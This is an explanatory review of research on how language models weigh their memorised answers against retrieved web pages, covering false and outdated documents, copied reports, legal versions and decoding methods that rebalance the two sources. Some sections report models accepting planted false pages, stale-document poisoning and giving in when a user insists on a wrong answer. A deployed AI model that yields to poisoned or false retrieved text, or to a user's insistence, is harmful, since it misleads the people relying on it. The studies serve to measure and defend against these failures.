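Some of these answers would have matched the document anyway, so Wallat and colleagues also calculate an acceptance rate. For a true document, they subtract the share of right answers the model gave without any document. For a false one, they subtract how often the model gave the same false answer after seeing the true document. GPT-OSS-120B's acceptance rate is 52 points for true reports of a change, 54 for false claims about stable facts and 53 for false reports of a change. By this measure, the model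 accepts documents at almost the same rate whether or not the fact can change.

When given a true document about a changed fact, models repeated their closed-book answer in only 5 to 19 per cent of cases, and some of those answers were right, so the lower scores for true changes aren't evidence that models were sticking to old answers. The test material may explain part of the shortfall. The false paragraphs were written around a single answer, while the true ones had to paraphrase a Wikipedia page. Also, 441 of the changed facts concern awards, and someone who wins a new award has still won the old ones.

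The stable group is also imperfect because it includes religion, citizenship and political party, which make up 27 per cent of the facts and can all change. Accepting a report that a politician has switched parties is less of a mistake than accepting a new birthplace.

Having the right answer in memory reduced models' acceptance of false claims more than the researchers suggest. They conclude that it had little effect, which is roughly right for Gemma. But GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false claim about a stable fact 43 per cent of the time when the right answer was in its memory, and 77 per cent when it was not. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 68 and 94 per cent. Larger models do use their memory to resist false documents, but this is different from identifying a fact as one that can't change.

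### Reasoning that rarely changes the answer

Six of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues had another model check whether they used mutability in this reasoning to choose between memory and the document. The checker agreed with a human on 94 per cent of a sample of 50. Such reasoning appeared in 3 to 36 per cent of cases for changed facts, depending on the model, but in at most 1.3 per cent for stable facts. The models sometimes mentioned that a person's team can change, but almost never that a birthplace can't. They were about as likely to mention change when the document was false as when it was true.

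The researchers then split the reasoning into three steps: noticing the conflict, recognising whether the fact can change, and using that judgement to accept or reject the document. They checked 1,000 pieces of reasoning about false claims on stable facts and 1,000 about true reports of a change.

| Step | Qwen3 8B, stable | Qwen3 8B, changed | GPT-OSS-120B, stable | GPT-OSS-120B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
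| Noticed a conflict | 17% | 10% | 42% | 20% |
| Recognised mutability | 17% | 29% | 79% | 91% |
| Used it to decide | 3% | 25% | 4% | 63% |

Qwen3 rarely detected a conflict on the stable facts, even though it could answer half of those questions without a document. GPT-OSS-120B usually identified whether a fact could change, but it almost never used this to reject a false document about a stable fact. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reaches its answer, so it could mention whether a fact can change without relying on that.

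### What supplying dates does

Wallat and colleagues added today's date and the model's training cutoff to the prompt, either alone or with an instruction to pay special attention to whether the answer changes over time. The effect was clearest in the two GPT-OSS models.

| Share of answers matching the document | Standard | With dates | With dates and advice on mutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B: true, changed fact | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% |
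| GPT-OSS-20B: false, changed fact | 44.7% | 54.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: false, stable fact | 58.6% | 59.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: true, changed fact | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: false, changed fact | 60.6% | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: false, stable fact | 57.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% |

Dates made both models more willing to accept reports of a change, whether true or false. The researchers call the benefit small and inconsistent, which is fair for the models as a group. But for GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between accepting true changes and accepting false claims about stable facts grew from 6 to 17 points. That model became more selective about which kinds of fact to update, but no better at telling a true update from a false one, because neither the date nor how readily a fact changes shows whether an update is true.

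The effect differed in other models. When Qwen3 had the dates, it accepted 6 points more of both the true and the false changes, while the DeepSeek model accepted slightly fewer of both. The researchers ran each condition once, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also tried stating when the document was written. Labelling it as from 2023 raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of reasoning about mutability on changed facts from 28 to 36 per cent, and labelling it as from 2025 lowered it to 20 per cent. The model may have reasoned more about change when the document seemed older than its own training data. But such reasoning would be most useful when the document was written after the training cutoff.

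### Are changing facts easier or harder to override?

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. *DynamicQA* (2024), from Augenstein's group, found that documents were less likely to override a model's answers about changeable facts than about fixed ones. *MuLan*, in which Fierro and colleagues sorted facts by mutability, found that answers about changeable facts were easier to override.

They used different measures. The *DynamicQA* researchers drew ten answers with a document and ten without, grouped each set by meaning, and compared the groups:

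persuasion = (1 / (R × U)) × Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

R is the number of groups without the document, and U is the number with it. Each p is a group's average distribution of token probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A higher score is meant to show a larger shift in the answers. But the average covers every pairing of groups, including those with different meanings, so the score can be above zero even if the document changes nothing. The score also doesn't show whether the answers shifted towards the document's, so the researchers separately counted how often a model switched to that answer.

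Fierro and colleagues instead chose facts that a model had answered correctly and confidently. They asked it to imagine that a fact was different and then complete a sentence about it. They counted the update as successful if the model gave exactly the replacement answer. This may test how readily a model follows a hypothetical more than how readily it accepts a claim from a web page.

In March 2026, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and then applied each study's test to the other's data. Both original results held up. The figures for Llama 2 Chat show what happened when the researchers swapped the tests:

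| Data | Test | Fixed facts overridden | Changing facts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DynamicQA* | *DynamicQA* | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| *DynamicQA* | *MuLan* | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| *MuLan* | *DynamicQA* | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| *MuLan* | *MuLan* | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the result depends on the data, not on the test. In the *MuLan* test on the *DynamicQA* data, two other models also updated changing facts less often than fixed ones, and a fourth showed almost no difference.

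The problem is probably how *DynamicQA* labels its facts. It uses a fact's Wikipedia edits as the sign that the fact changes, and its fixed and changing facts come from the same kinds of question, such as who directed a film. A corrected spelling can make a film's director look like a changing fact. Of the 2,495 facts labelled as changing, 1,369 had an edit count of two, only one more than the fixed facts. *MuLan* classifies facts by type, which is a better guide to whether they can change.

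On the better-labelled data, changing facts seem at least as easy to override as fixed ones. They may not be easier to override in every model, though. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, only the middle one updated changing facts more often than fixed facts with a single answer (47 per cent against 38 per cent). The other two showed differences of less than a percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether documents reliably resolve conflicts over changing facts.

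In the *MuLan* data, models working without a document also answered questions about changing facts less accurately and less confidently than questions about stable facts. They may give up these answers more easily because they know them less well, in which case the effect would have little to do with recognising that the facts can change.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from memory or from the document. They have studied attention heads, which are small units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yu and colleagues (2023) found some heads that promote the memorised answer and others that promote the answer in the input. Jin and colleagues (2024) described the same division between "memory heads" and "context heads", although each head only tends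 towards one function.

The labels don't always apply. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2025) found heads switching roles after slight changes to the conflict. A label based on one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Altering several heads at once also didn't produce the sum of their separate effects.

The behaviour that these heads are supposed to explain also varies with the prompt's wording and the model's training. Yu's group used a single wording for its test sentences about capital cities. When Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording, Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers differed by up to 95 points between prompts, such as a plain question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course". Training after the initial stage lowered the rate by 13 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in one version of Ministral-3.

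Larger models gave the memorised answer more often overall, partly because small models had never learned many of the facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give.

### Correcting a wrong first answer

When an assistant can search, the conflict often begins with an answer the model has already given. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models could then correct themselves. They used hard questions that require several facts and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each model, they recorded a wrong answer given without access to the documents and put it back into the conversation.

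In one experiment, researchers gave models passages that contained the right answer, didn't let them search, and varied how the conversation presented the wrong answer.

| Model | No earlier answer | Assistant had stated it confidently | User insisted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% right | 57.2% right | 40.3% right |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% right | 92.9% right | 82.4% right |

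When the assistant had confidently stated the wrong answer, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, like GPT-OSS, stayed about as accurate as they were with no earlier answer, with a difference of about a point at most. Three of the four models could therefore correct themselves when given the evidence, but Nemotron often repeated its mistake. When the user insisted on the false claim, GPT-OSS declined to answer more often than it agreed, so its lower accuracy came only partly from accepting the claim. The user's prompt also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that request from that of the user's certainty.

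An earlier wrong answer did more harm when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer. With no earlier answer in the conversation, Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions. When the conversation included a confident wrong answer, Gemma repeated it on 160 of them. A failed search can therefore leave a user with an error the model would have avoided without the earlier answer.

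In another experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron had to search for themselves. Even when the researchers put a page with the right answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36 to 46 per cent of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the input worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage inserted the same way. This fits Kale's finding that GPT-5 did better when software ran the search for it.

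Returning more search results did little to improve accuracy. When the number of results per search rose from five to 20 in a test on 100 questions, searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained answers. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points.

In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its input from the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. When it gave an answer that the scoring software could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. The experiments with placed pages and passages used only 25 or 26 questions per model, and both models are much smaller than the leading assistants, so the exact rates may not carry over.

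## When the retrieved text is more likely to be right

In those experiments, the researchers knew which answer was right. An assistant answering a user does not, and the usual reason for preferring a retrieved page is that it is more recent. The argument goes like this:

1. The fact may have changed since the model's training cutoff.
2. The page is newer than the model's training data.
3. Newer text describes the present state of affairs.
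4. So the answer on the page should replace the stored one.

This argument works when yesterday's match report names a club's new coach. It fails at the first premise for Juan Soto's birthplace, because a birthplace doesn't change. A page that gives a different one is mistaken or about somebody else, however recent it is. Even when all the premises hold, a recent page can contain an error, so the conclusion also depends on how reliable the page and the assistant's memory are.

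### The odds for the page

Let m be the chance that the stored answer is right, which an assistant can estimate from how often the fact changes, and let r be the chance that the page is right. (In earlier formulas, r stood for a yearly rate of change.) Assume for now that a mistake in one source makes a mistake in the other no more likely, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over many possibilities. A disagreement can then come about in three ways:

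- The page is right and memory is wrong, with probability r(1 − m).
- Memory is right and the page is wrong, with probability m(1 − r).
- Both are wrong in different ways, with probability close to (1 − m)(1 − r).

The odds for the page against memory are therefore

r(1 − m) : m(1 − r)

Multiplying out gives r − rm on the left and m − rm on the right. Both sides subtract rm, so the page is more likely to be right exactly when r is greater than m.

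The table applies this to the coach and the birthplace, with a page that is 85 per cent likely to be right.

| Question | m | r | Page right | Memory right | Both wrong | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches the club? | 0.45 | 0.85 | 76% | 11% | 13% | 7 to 1 for the page |
| Where was Soto born? | 0.98 | 0.85 | 10% | 88% | 2% | 9 to 1 for memory |

For the coach, it is slightly more likely that the page and the assistant's memory are both wrong than that the memory is right. So an assistant with a reason to reject the page should search again instead of going back to its remembered answer.

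The result is sensitive to both numbers. Just after the cutoff, when the stored name is 95 per cent likely to be right, the odds would favour memory over the same page by about 3 to 1. Pages about birthplaces are probably more than 85 per cent reliable. If they are 97 per cent reliable, the odds favouring memory on Soto's birthplace shrink to 1.5 to 1, which is close to even.

### Pages older than the model

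A page about a team's former coach can match a search query as well as a page about the current one. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers, which are programs that order search results before a model reads them. For each of 7,316 queries about the latest state of a fact, the re-ranker had to find the one current Wikipedia passage among 50 others that were outdated or did not contain the answer. Every passage included its date.

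A re-ranker earned 1 point for ranking the up-to-date passage first, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. One built on GPT-4o ranked that passage in the top five at least 97 per cent of the time but averaged about 0.49, roughly what it would earn by ranking it second on every query. The best average on queries that explicitly asked for recent information was 0.66. Of the passages that re-rankers wrongly placed above the up-to-date one, 84 to 98 per cent were outdated, though this may partly reflect how many outdated passages were in the pool.

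A method that always favours newer passages raised a re-ranker's score on changing facts from 0.62 to 0.78, but lowered its score on questions where recency was unimportant from 0.61 to 0.40.

A page goes out of date in the same way as a model's memory. Suppose an article about the club was 95 per cent likely to be right when it appeared three years ago. At 0.5 changes of coach a year, it now has a 21 per cent chance of being right, and the formula favours memory by 3 to 1. The real odds favour memory more strongly because the two sources describe the same club at different times. Unless a former coach has returned, the page can be right today only if the club has kept its coach for three years and the model's memory was wrong from the start. The probability of that is about 1 per cent. The probability that memory is right and the page is wrong is about 25 per cent, so the odds are about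 23 to 1 in favour of memory.

Agreement between an old page and memory is also weak evidence that a name is right today. If the page dates from just before the training cutoff, it confirms only that the name was right then, and the chance that it is right today rises only from 45 to 47 per cent. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the errors in the page and in memory were independent. With ten equally likely wrong names, the odds would then be 46 to 1 that the name was right.

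Many wrong answers about changing facts name the previous holder of a post, which makes the errors harder to catch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's error more often when they already gave that wrong answer a high probability.

Outdated pages can also mislead a model whose memory is correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. The researchers gave a model outdated documents and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a document.

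In a test on about 50 questions per model, a document overturned 30 per cent of Llama 3.1's right answers and 37 per cent of Qwen2.5's when the models were not told to trust it. When they were told to follow it, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. In a separate stress test, a newer model, GPT-5.5, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. Each document contained only a year and a short recommendation, so the models had fewer clues than a full web page would give.

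### Newer text that does not apply

A recent, accurate page may describe a change that hasn't happened yet. If a club announces in May that a new coach will start in July, the name the assistant remembers is still right in June. With laws, the gap is often longer. Vietnam's 2015 Criminal Code took effect only on 1 January 2018, so for about two years the newest code was not the one in force. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) matched citations in published legal answers to versions of statutes, then used the wording of the answers to correct the matches. The corrections moved 517 citations from the 2015 code back to the 1999 code, 442 of them from answers published in 2016 and 2017.

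A new law can also be in force without governing a particular case, since courts usually apply the law from the time of the events. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a 2016 guarantee may have to apply the law that preceded China's 2021 Civil Code. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half of them under the older laws. In August 2026 they reported that all nine models they tested scored above 70 per cent on samples of new-law cases and below 25 per cent on old-law cases.

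Most of the errors came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied. Ignorance of the law was probably not the main cause, because the same models identified which version a provision came from 88 to 100 per cent of the time. A hint about which period's law applies raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13 to 50 per cent. The models worked from the facts of each case without retrieving statutes, so the study shows a general preference for newer law that retrieved text could strengthen or weaken.

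*NitiBench+* (2026) gave models the text of Thai laws, either the current version or the one in force at the time of a decision. The version in force at the time raised agreement with the expected result by only 1.6 percentage points for amended provisions and 4.5 for repealed ones, but it improved the quality of the legal reasoning more. In the Bangladeshi customs test, Sobhani and colleagues put a misleading statement from the wrong version into the prompt. Even when the models were also given the correct documents, none answered more than 28 per cent of these 116 questions correctly.

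The date of a law does not always settle which text applies. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes Korean cases that depend on transitional provisions, which keep an old rule in force for some people after a new one starts. In the United States, the amounts used in a tax calculation must match the tax year, which may have ended by the time someone asks. For questions like these, r must be the chance that the page gives the rule for the relevant person and period, so a page with the newest rule can have a low r even if every sentence on it is true.

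### Pages that disagree and pages that copy

The formula compares memory with one page, but a search usually returns several, and they often conflict. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran 1,510 unambiguous questions through Google and had people read up to ten results for each. About a quarter of the questions produced conflicting answers. For example, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

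Only 29 per cent of the questions with conflicts had an answer that at least half of the results supported, so counting the results for each answer would often not have settled the conflict. GPT-4o mini gave the exact reference answer to 43 per cent of the questions with conflicts and 54 per cent of the others, although the questions with conflicts may also have been harder. The figure of one quarter is approximate, because one person judged each question and an expert who rechecked 50 of them agreed only moderately with the original judgements about which had conflicts.

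When several pages do agree, some may be copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers under the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only 28 per cent of the collection and will have missed many copies. The software also failed to detect any of the test articles that language models had reworded.

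Copying makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose memory names Smith as the coach and a page names Jones, with odds of 7 to 1 for Jones. A second page that also names Jones multiplies those odds by

chance of naming Jones if Jones is right ÷ chance of naming Jones if Smith is right

If the second page rests on its own reporting and there are ten equally likely wrong names, the multiplier is 0.85 ÷ 0.015, or about 57, and the odds for Jones rise from 7 to 1 to nearly 400 to 1. If the second page is a reprint, it would name Jones whether or not that is the right name, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 1, however many more reprints there are.

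### The wrong person and false pages

An accurate page may be about a different person with the same name. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests models on which team "Jordan Harris (ice hockey)" plays for. Without "ice hockey", a search could return other people called Jordan Harris. If a page is 95 per cent accurate but only 70 per cent likely to be about the right person, r is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. At that value, the page is still more likely than the model's memory to be right about a coach, but much less likely to be right about a birthplace.

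Someone may also have planted a false page. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about those claims.

### Cues for estimating r

An assistant can't look up the value of r, but the page and the other search results contain clues to it.

Only a page published after the model's training cutoff can report a change the model missed. But models make limited use of dates. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old recommendation and dated the question either before or after the recommendation lapsed. Changing the date had only a modest effect on the answers. Re-ranking search results partly by date reduced the harm from outdated documents by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, but wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list.

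Some dates don't show how old the content is. Software often records the date it collected a page, which can be long after the page was written. Oh and colleagues gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and a collection date. An older version listed Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. They then swapped the collection dates, which were one day apart, and changed nothing else.

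When the older version's collection date matched the date in the question, five open models lost 38 to 51 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77 to 28 per cent. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. The loss was much smaller when the collection dates were far from the date in the question, as they often would be in practice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points in a test on 128 pages, too little to distinguish from chance.

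The date of the event matters more than the date of the page. An article from this week may recount a club's 2019 season, and a page from last year may announce an appointment that starts next month. Models do better when a text states the period in which a fact applies. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the date on which the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Few web pages carry such an expiry date, but legal databases often do. The system in *Asking For An Old Friend* reads the date in a user's question and gives the model only the versions of the statute that were valid on that date.

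Models clearly use the kind of source as a cue. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with an invented source for each fact. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. All of them also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

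Repetition easily overrode this preference. When a claim from one social media user appeared twice, all the models shifted towards it from the government's version, by about 30 percentage points on average. When the claim appeared once but was attributed to two users, they mostly kept to the government's version, so repeating the text influenced them more than adding a second source.

A reputable source isn't always a current one. A government page that nobody has updated since an election is less likely than a local newspaper to name the new minister. In the study of Google results, Liu, Ning and colleagues kept only pages from trusted sources. GPT-4o mini's score on questions with conflicts fell from 59 to 57 out of 100, and its overall score fell from 67 to 62, perhaps because the filter also removed pages with the right answer.

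Independent confirmation is the most valuable cue that retrieved text is right, if the assistant can establish that the sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) recommends tracing each page to its "evidence root", the interview, measurement or dataset that its support originally came from. Two newspapers that print the same press release share one root.

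Metales and colleagues used 80 false claims about invented people to test whether models distinguish copies of a report from separate reports. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
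| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models were far more likely to accept a claim from three copies of a report than from one report, and a note saying the copies came from the same source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose less from one report to three copies, and that rise could be due to chance. The model rejected or declined to judge every claim that came with the note. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, although different wording does not prove that the reports were independent. Accepting a single report is not necessarily a mistake, since the models had no other information about these people. All four models are also older or smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026.

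Finally, an assistant can check whether a change in the world would explain the disagreement. Models almost never checked this for the stable facts in Wallat and colleagues' experiment. The wording of a page can also show the direction of a change. If the model remembers Smith as the coach, a page that lists only Jones could date from before or after Smith's time. A report that Jones replaced Smith in March shows that Jones came later and explains why the model remembers Smith.

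## Methods for weighing memory against retrieved text

A model that reads a page and then answers does not calculate how likely the page and its own memory are to be correct. Researchers have built methods that try to weigh the two. A good method should help a model accept correct pages without making it more likely to accept false ones. A fair test needs both kinds of page, because a model could accept every correct page by always following what it reads, or reject every false one by always ignoring it.

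### ClashEval and the price of resisting a page

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran such a test in *ClashEval*, with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a page that contained the answer. To make false pages, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to three degrees. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

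The table covers cases in which only one source was right, for three of the six models.

| Model | Followed a false page, giving up a right answer | Followed a correct page, giving up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o and the Claude Opus of 2024 accepted correct pages equally often, but GPT-4o was about twice as likely to accept a false one. A model can therefore reject more false pages without rejecting more correct ones.

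Models followed the page less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the chance of following the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points. Models also followed the page less often when the page's false answer was further from the truth. This gives little protection against outdated pages, because last year's visa fee usually looks as plausible as this year's.

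The researchers used the first tendency to build a correction. The model answers once with the page and once without it, and software keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Because probabilities tend to be high whenever a page is present, a second version compares each answer's percentile rank among answers of the same kind. An answer from memory can then beat a page-based answer that has a higher probability but a lower rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 per cent to 69.3 per cent with the first version and 75.4 per cent with the second.

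These accuracy figures give equal weight to cases where the page is right and cases where memory is right. The published error rates imply that the second version cut GPT-4o's acceptance of false pages from 61 to about 21 per cent, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong stored answer from 4 to about 17 per cent. The correction therefore prevents about 39 errors for every 100 false pages and causes about 13 for every 100 correct ones. It causes more errors than it prevents if the page is right more than about three times as often as memory, as with the football coach, where the odds were 7 to 1 in favour of the page.

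### Context-aware decoding

A method called context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses each token. It works on the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute the scores with and without the page and combine them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with page − α × score without page

The weight α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In terms of probabilities, each candidate's new probability is proportional to

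P(with page) × (P(with page) / P(without page))^α

The fraction measures how much the page raised the candidate's probability. In the Juan Soto example, suppose there are two candidate teams and α = 1, the value Shi and colleagues used for conflicts. Suppose also that a page about his move to the Mets raises the probability of "Mets" from 0.1 to 0.4, which is not enough to change the answer.

| Candidate | Without page | With page | Product | Adjusted probability |
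|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padres | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Mets | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The adjustment corrects the answer. But a false page that raised "White Sox" from 0.1 to 0.4 would produce the same figures, and the model would answer "White Sox". With a fixed positive weight, the formula always boosts whatever the page made more likely.

The adjustment also penalises strong memories, because for the same probabilities after reading a page, it favours the page more if the model was more certain beforehand. Suppose the model gives Santo Domingo a probability of 0.99 as Soto's birthplace and Havana 0.01, and a false page naming Havana changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The adjustment then raises the probability of Havana to about 98 per cent.

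Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, which Longpre's group had created by substituting names in passages. The test counts the substituted name as the right answer, so the score measures how often the model repeats false information from the passage. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. With the original passages, its score rose from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent, so the method helped with correct passages too. The researchers illustrate the method with a real change, Argentina's third World Cup win in 2022, but their experiments on conflicts use substituted names and proverbs with altered endings.

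### Adjusting the weight

A fixed weight can produce a wrong answer even when the page agrees with memory. Suppose a page lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises that of an unrelated word from 0.001 to 0.05. With α = 1, the products are 0.85 for the right answer and 2.5 for the unrelated word, so the model outputs the unrelated word.

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of harm with 500 passages edited to contain the model's own answer. It also proposed a variable weight, which sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from 0 to 1 of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B gave the answer in the passage.

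| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Fixed weight | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

The variable weight removes most of the harm when the sources agree. It doesn't help the model tell which source is right when they disagree, because it depends only on the size of the disagreement. In the Soto example, α would be about 0.09 for both the true page and the false one. The probability of "Mets" or "White Sox" would rise only from 40 to 44 per cent, and the model would still answer "Padres".

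Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, usually use the model's token probabilities either with or without the retrieved page, instead of mixing the two sets. If the sets are similar and one token is clearly the most likely without the page, the software ignores the page for that token. Otherwise it uses the probabilities with the page, unless they don't clearly favour one token, in which case it mixes the two sets. Mixing was needed for only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens.

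The new method protects right answers from pages that are on topic but don't answer the question. In one example, a model correctly dates the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to 1 January 1979. Given a page that mentions an announcement in 1978, it changes its answer to "1978" unless it uses the new method. On questions paired with misleading pages of this kind, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44 per cent without the page, 36 per cent with the page and ordinary decoding, and 46 per cent with the page and the new method. The size of the benefit is uncertain for the 8-billion-parameter version, because different parts of the paper report scores of 66, 47 and 30 per cent on such pages.

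The method gives no comparable protection against a page that states a false answer. On NQ-Swap, it raised the rate at which the 70-billion-parameter model repeated the substituted name from 52 to 69 per cent. It could also preserve outdated answers. In the Soto example, the model assigns "Padres" a high probability without the page, and the page changes the probabilities only slightly, so the software would ignore it.

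### Comparing two finished answers

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, let the model finish both answers, one from memory and one from retrieved passages, and then choose between them. The choice depends on a trust score:

M = [L(page's answer) − L(stored answer)] + 0.5 × [S(page's answer) − S(stored answer)]

L is the answer's average log-probability per token when the model sees only the question. S is how much that average rises when the researchers add the question to the passages. A name that a passage merely repeats is likely to have a high average even without the question, so its S is likely to be small. The software uses the page's answer if M is above −1.5 and otherwise keeps the stored answer.

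If the model gives "Padres" a probability of 0.9 from memory and "Mets" 0.1, the first part of the score is −2.2. For the page's answer to be chosen, the question must raise the probability of "Mets" more than four times as much as that of "Padres". If the odds from memory are 99 to 1 for "Padres", the required factor is nearly 500. Context-aware decoding boosts the page's answer more when memory is strong, while TrustMargin requires stronger evidence from the page. TrustMargin's requirement protects a correct memory of a birthplace, but it also protects an outdated memory of a player's team.

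The researchers tested three Llama models on two sets of questions that require several facts, with 20 Wikipedia passages for each question. They scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3 from memory, 36.3 with the passages and 42.6 with TrustMargin. Always choosing the better of the answer from memory and the answer with the passages would have scored about 50.

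TrustMargin improves on using either source alone, but it still makes many wrong choices. It chose the stored answer in 60 per cent of cases where that answer was better, and the retrieved answer in 76 per cent of cases where that was better. At these rates, always choosing the retrieved answer would lead to fewer wrong choices if it were better more than about 2.5 times as often as the stored one.

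All of these methods need token probabilities, except the simplest prompting methods related to context-aware decoding. Companies behind closed models often don't provide these probabilities, but outsiders can use prompts with any model.

### Staged prompts

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, wrote a prompt that takes a model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the page implies.
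2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

They tested the prompt on Epi-Scale, a benchmark of 2,250 questions from existing sets, each with an original page and an altered one. A language model had altered the pages by swapping names, shifting dates, adding contradictions or inserting distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these results:

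| Prompt | Altered pages | Original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Five steps | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The prompt raises accuracy by 15 points on altered pages but lowers it by almost 18 on original ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 54 per cent of pages are altered. That share would be unusually high for a search engine. A simpler instruction, to use the page but override it when it conflicts with established facts, achieves much of the same gain on altered pages, scoring 73.5 per cent.

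The results for shifted dates are the most relevant to changing facts. The five steps scored 71.3 per cent on shifted dates and the ordinary prompt scored 68.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues described this as greater robustness to "temporal drift" in the abstract they posted in May 2026, but the claim does not appear in the revised paper. The fourth step is also poorly suited to facts that change. A false report that a club has a new coach doesn't violate history or science, and a true one may contradict the history that the model learned.

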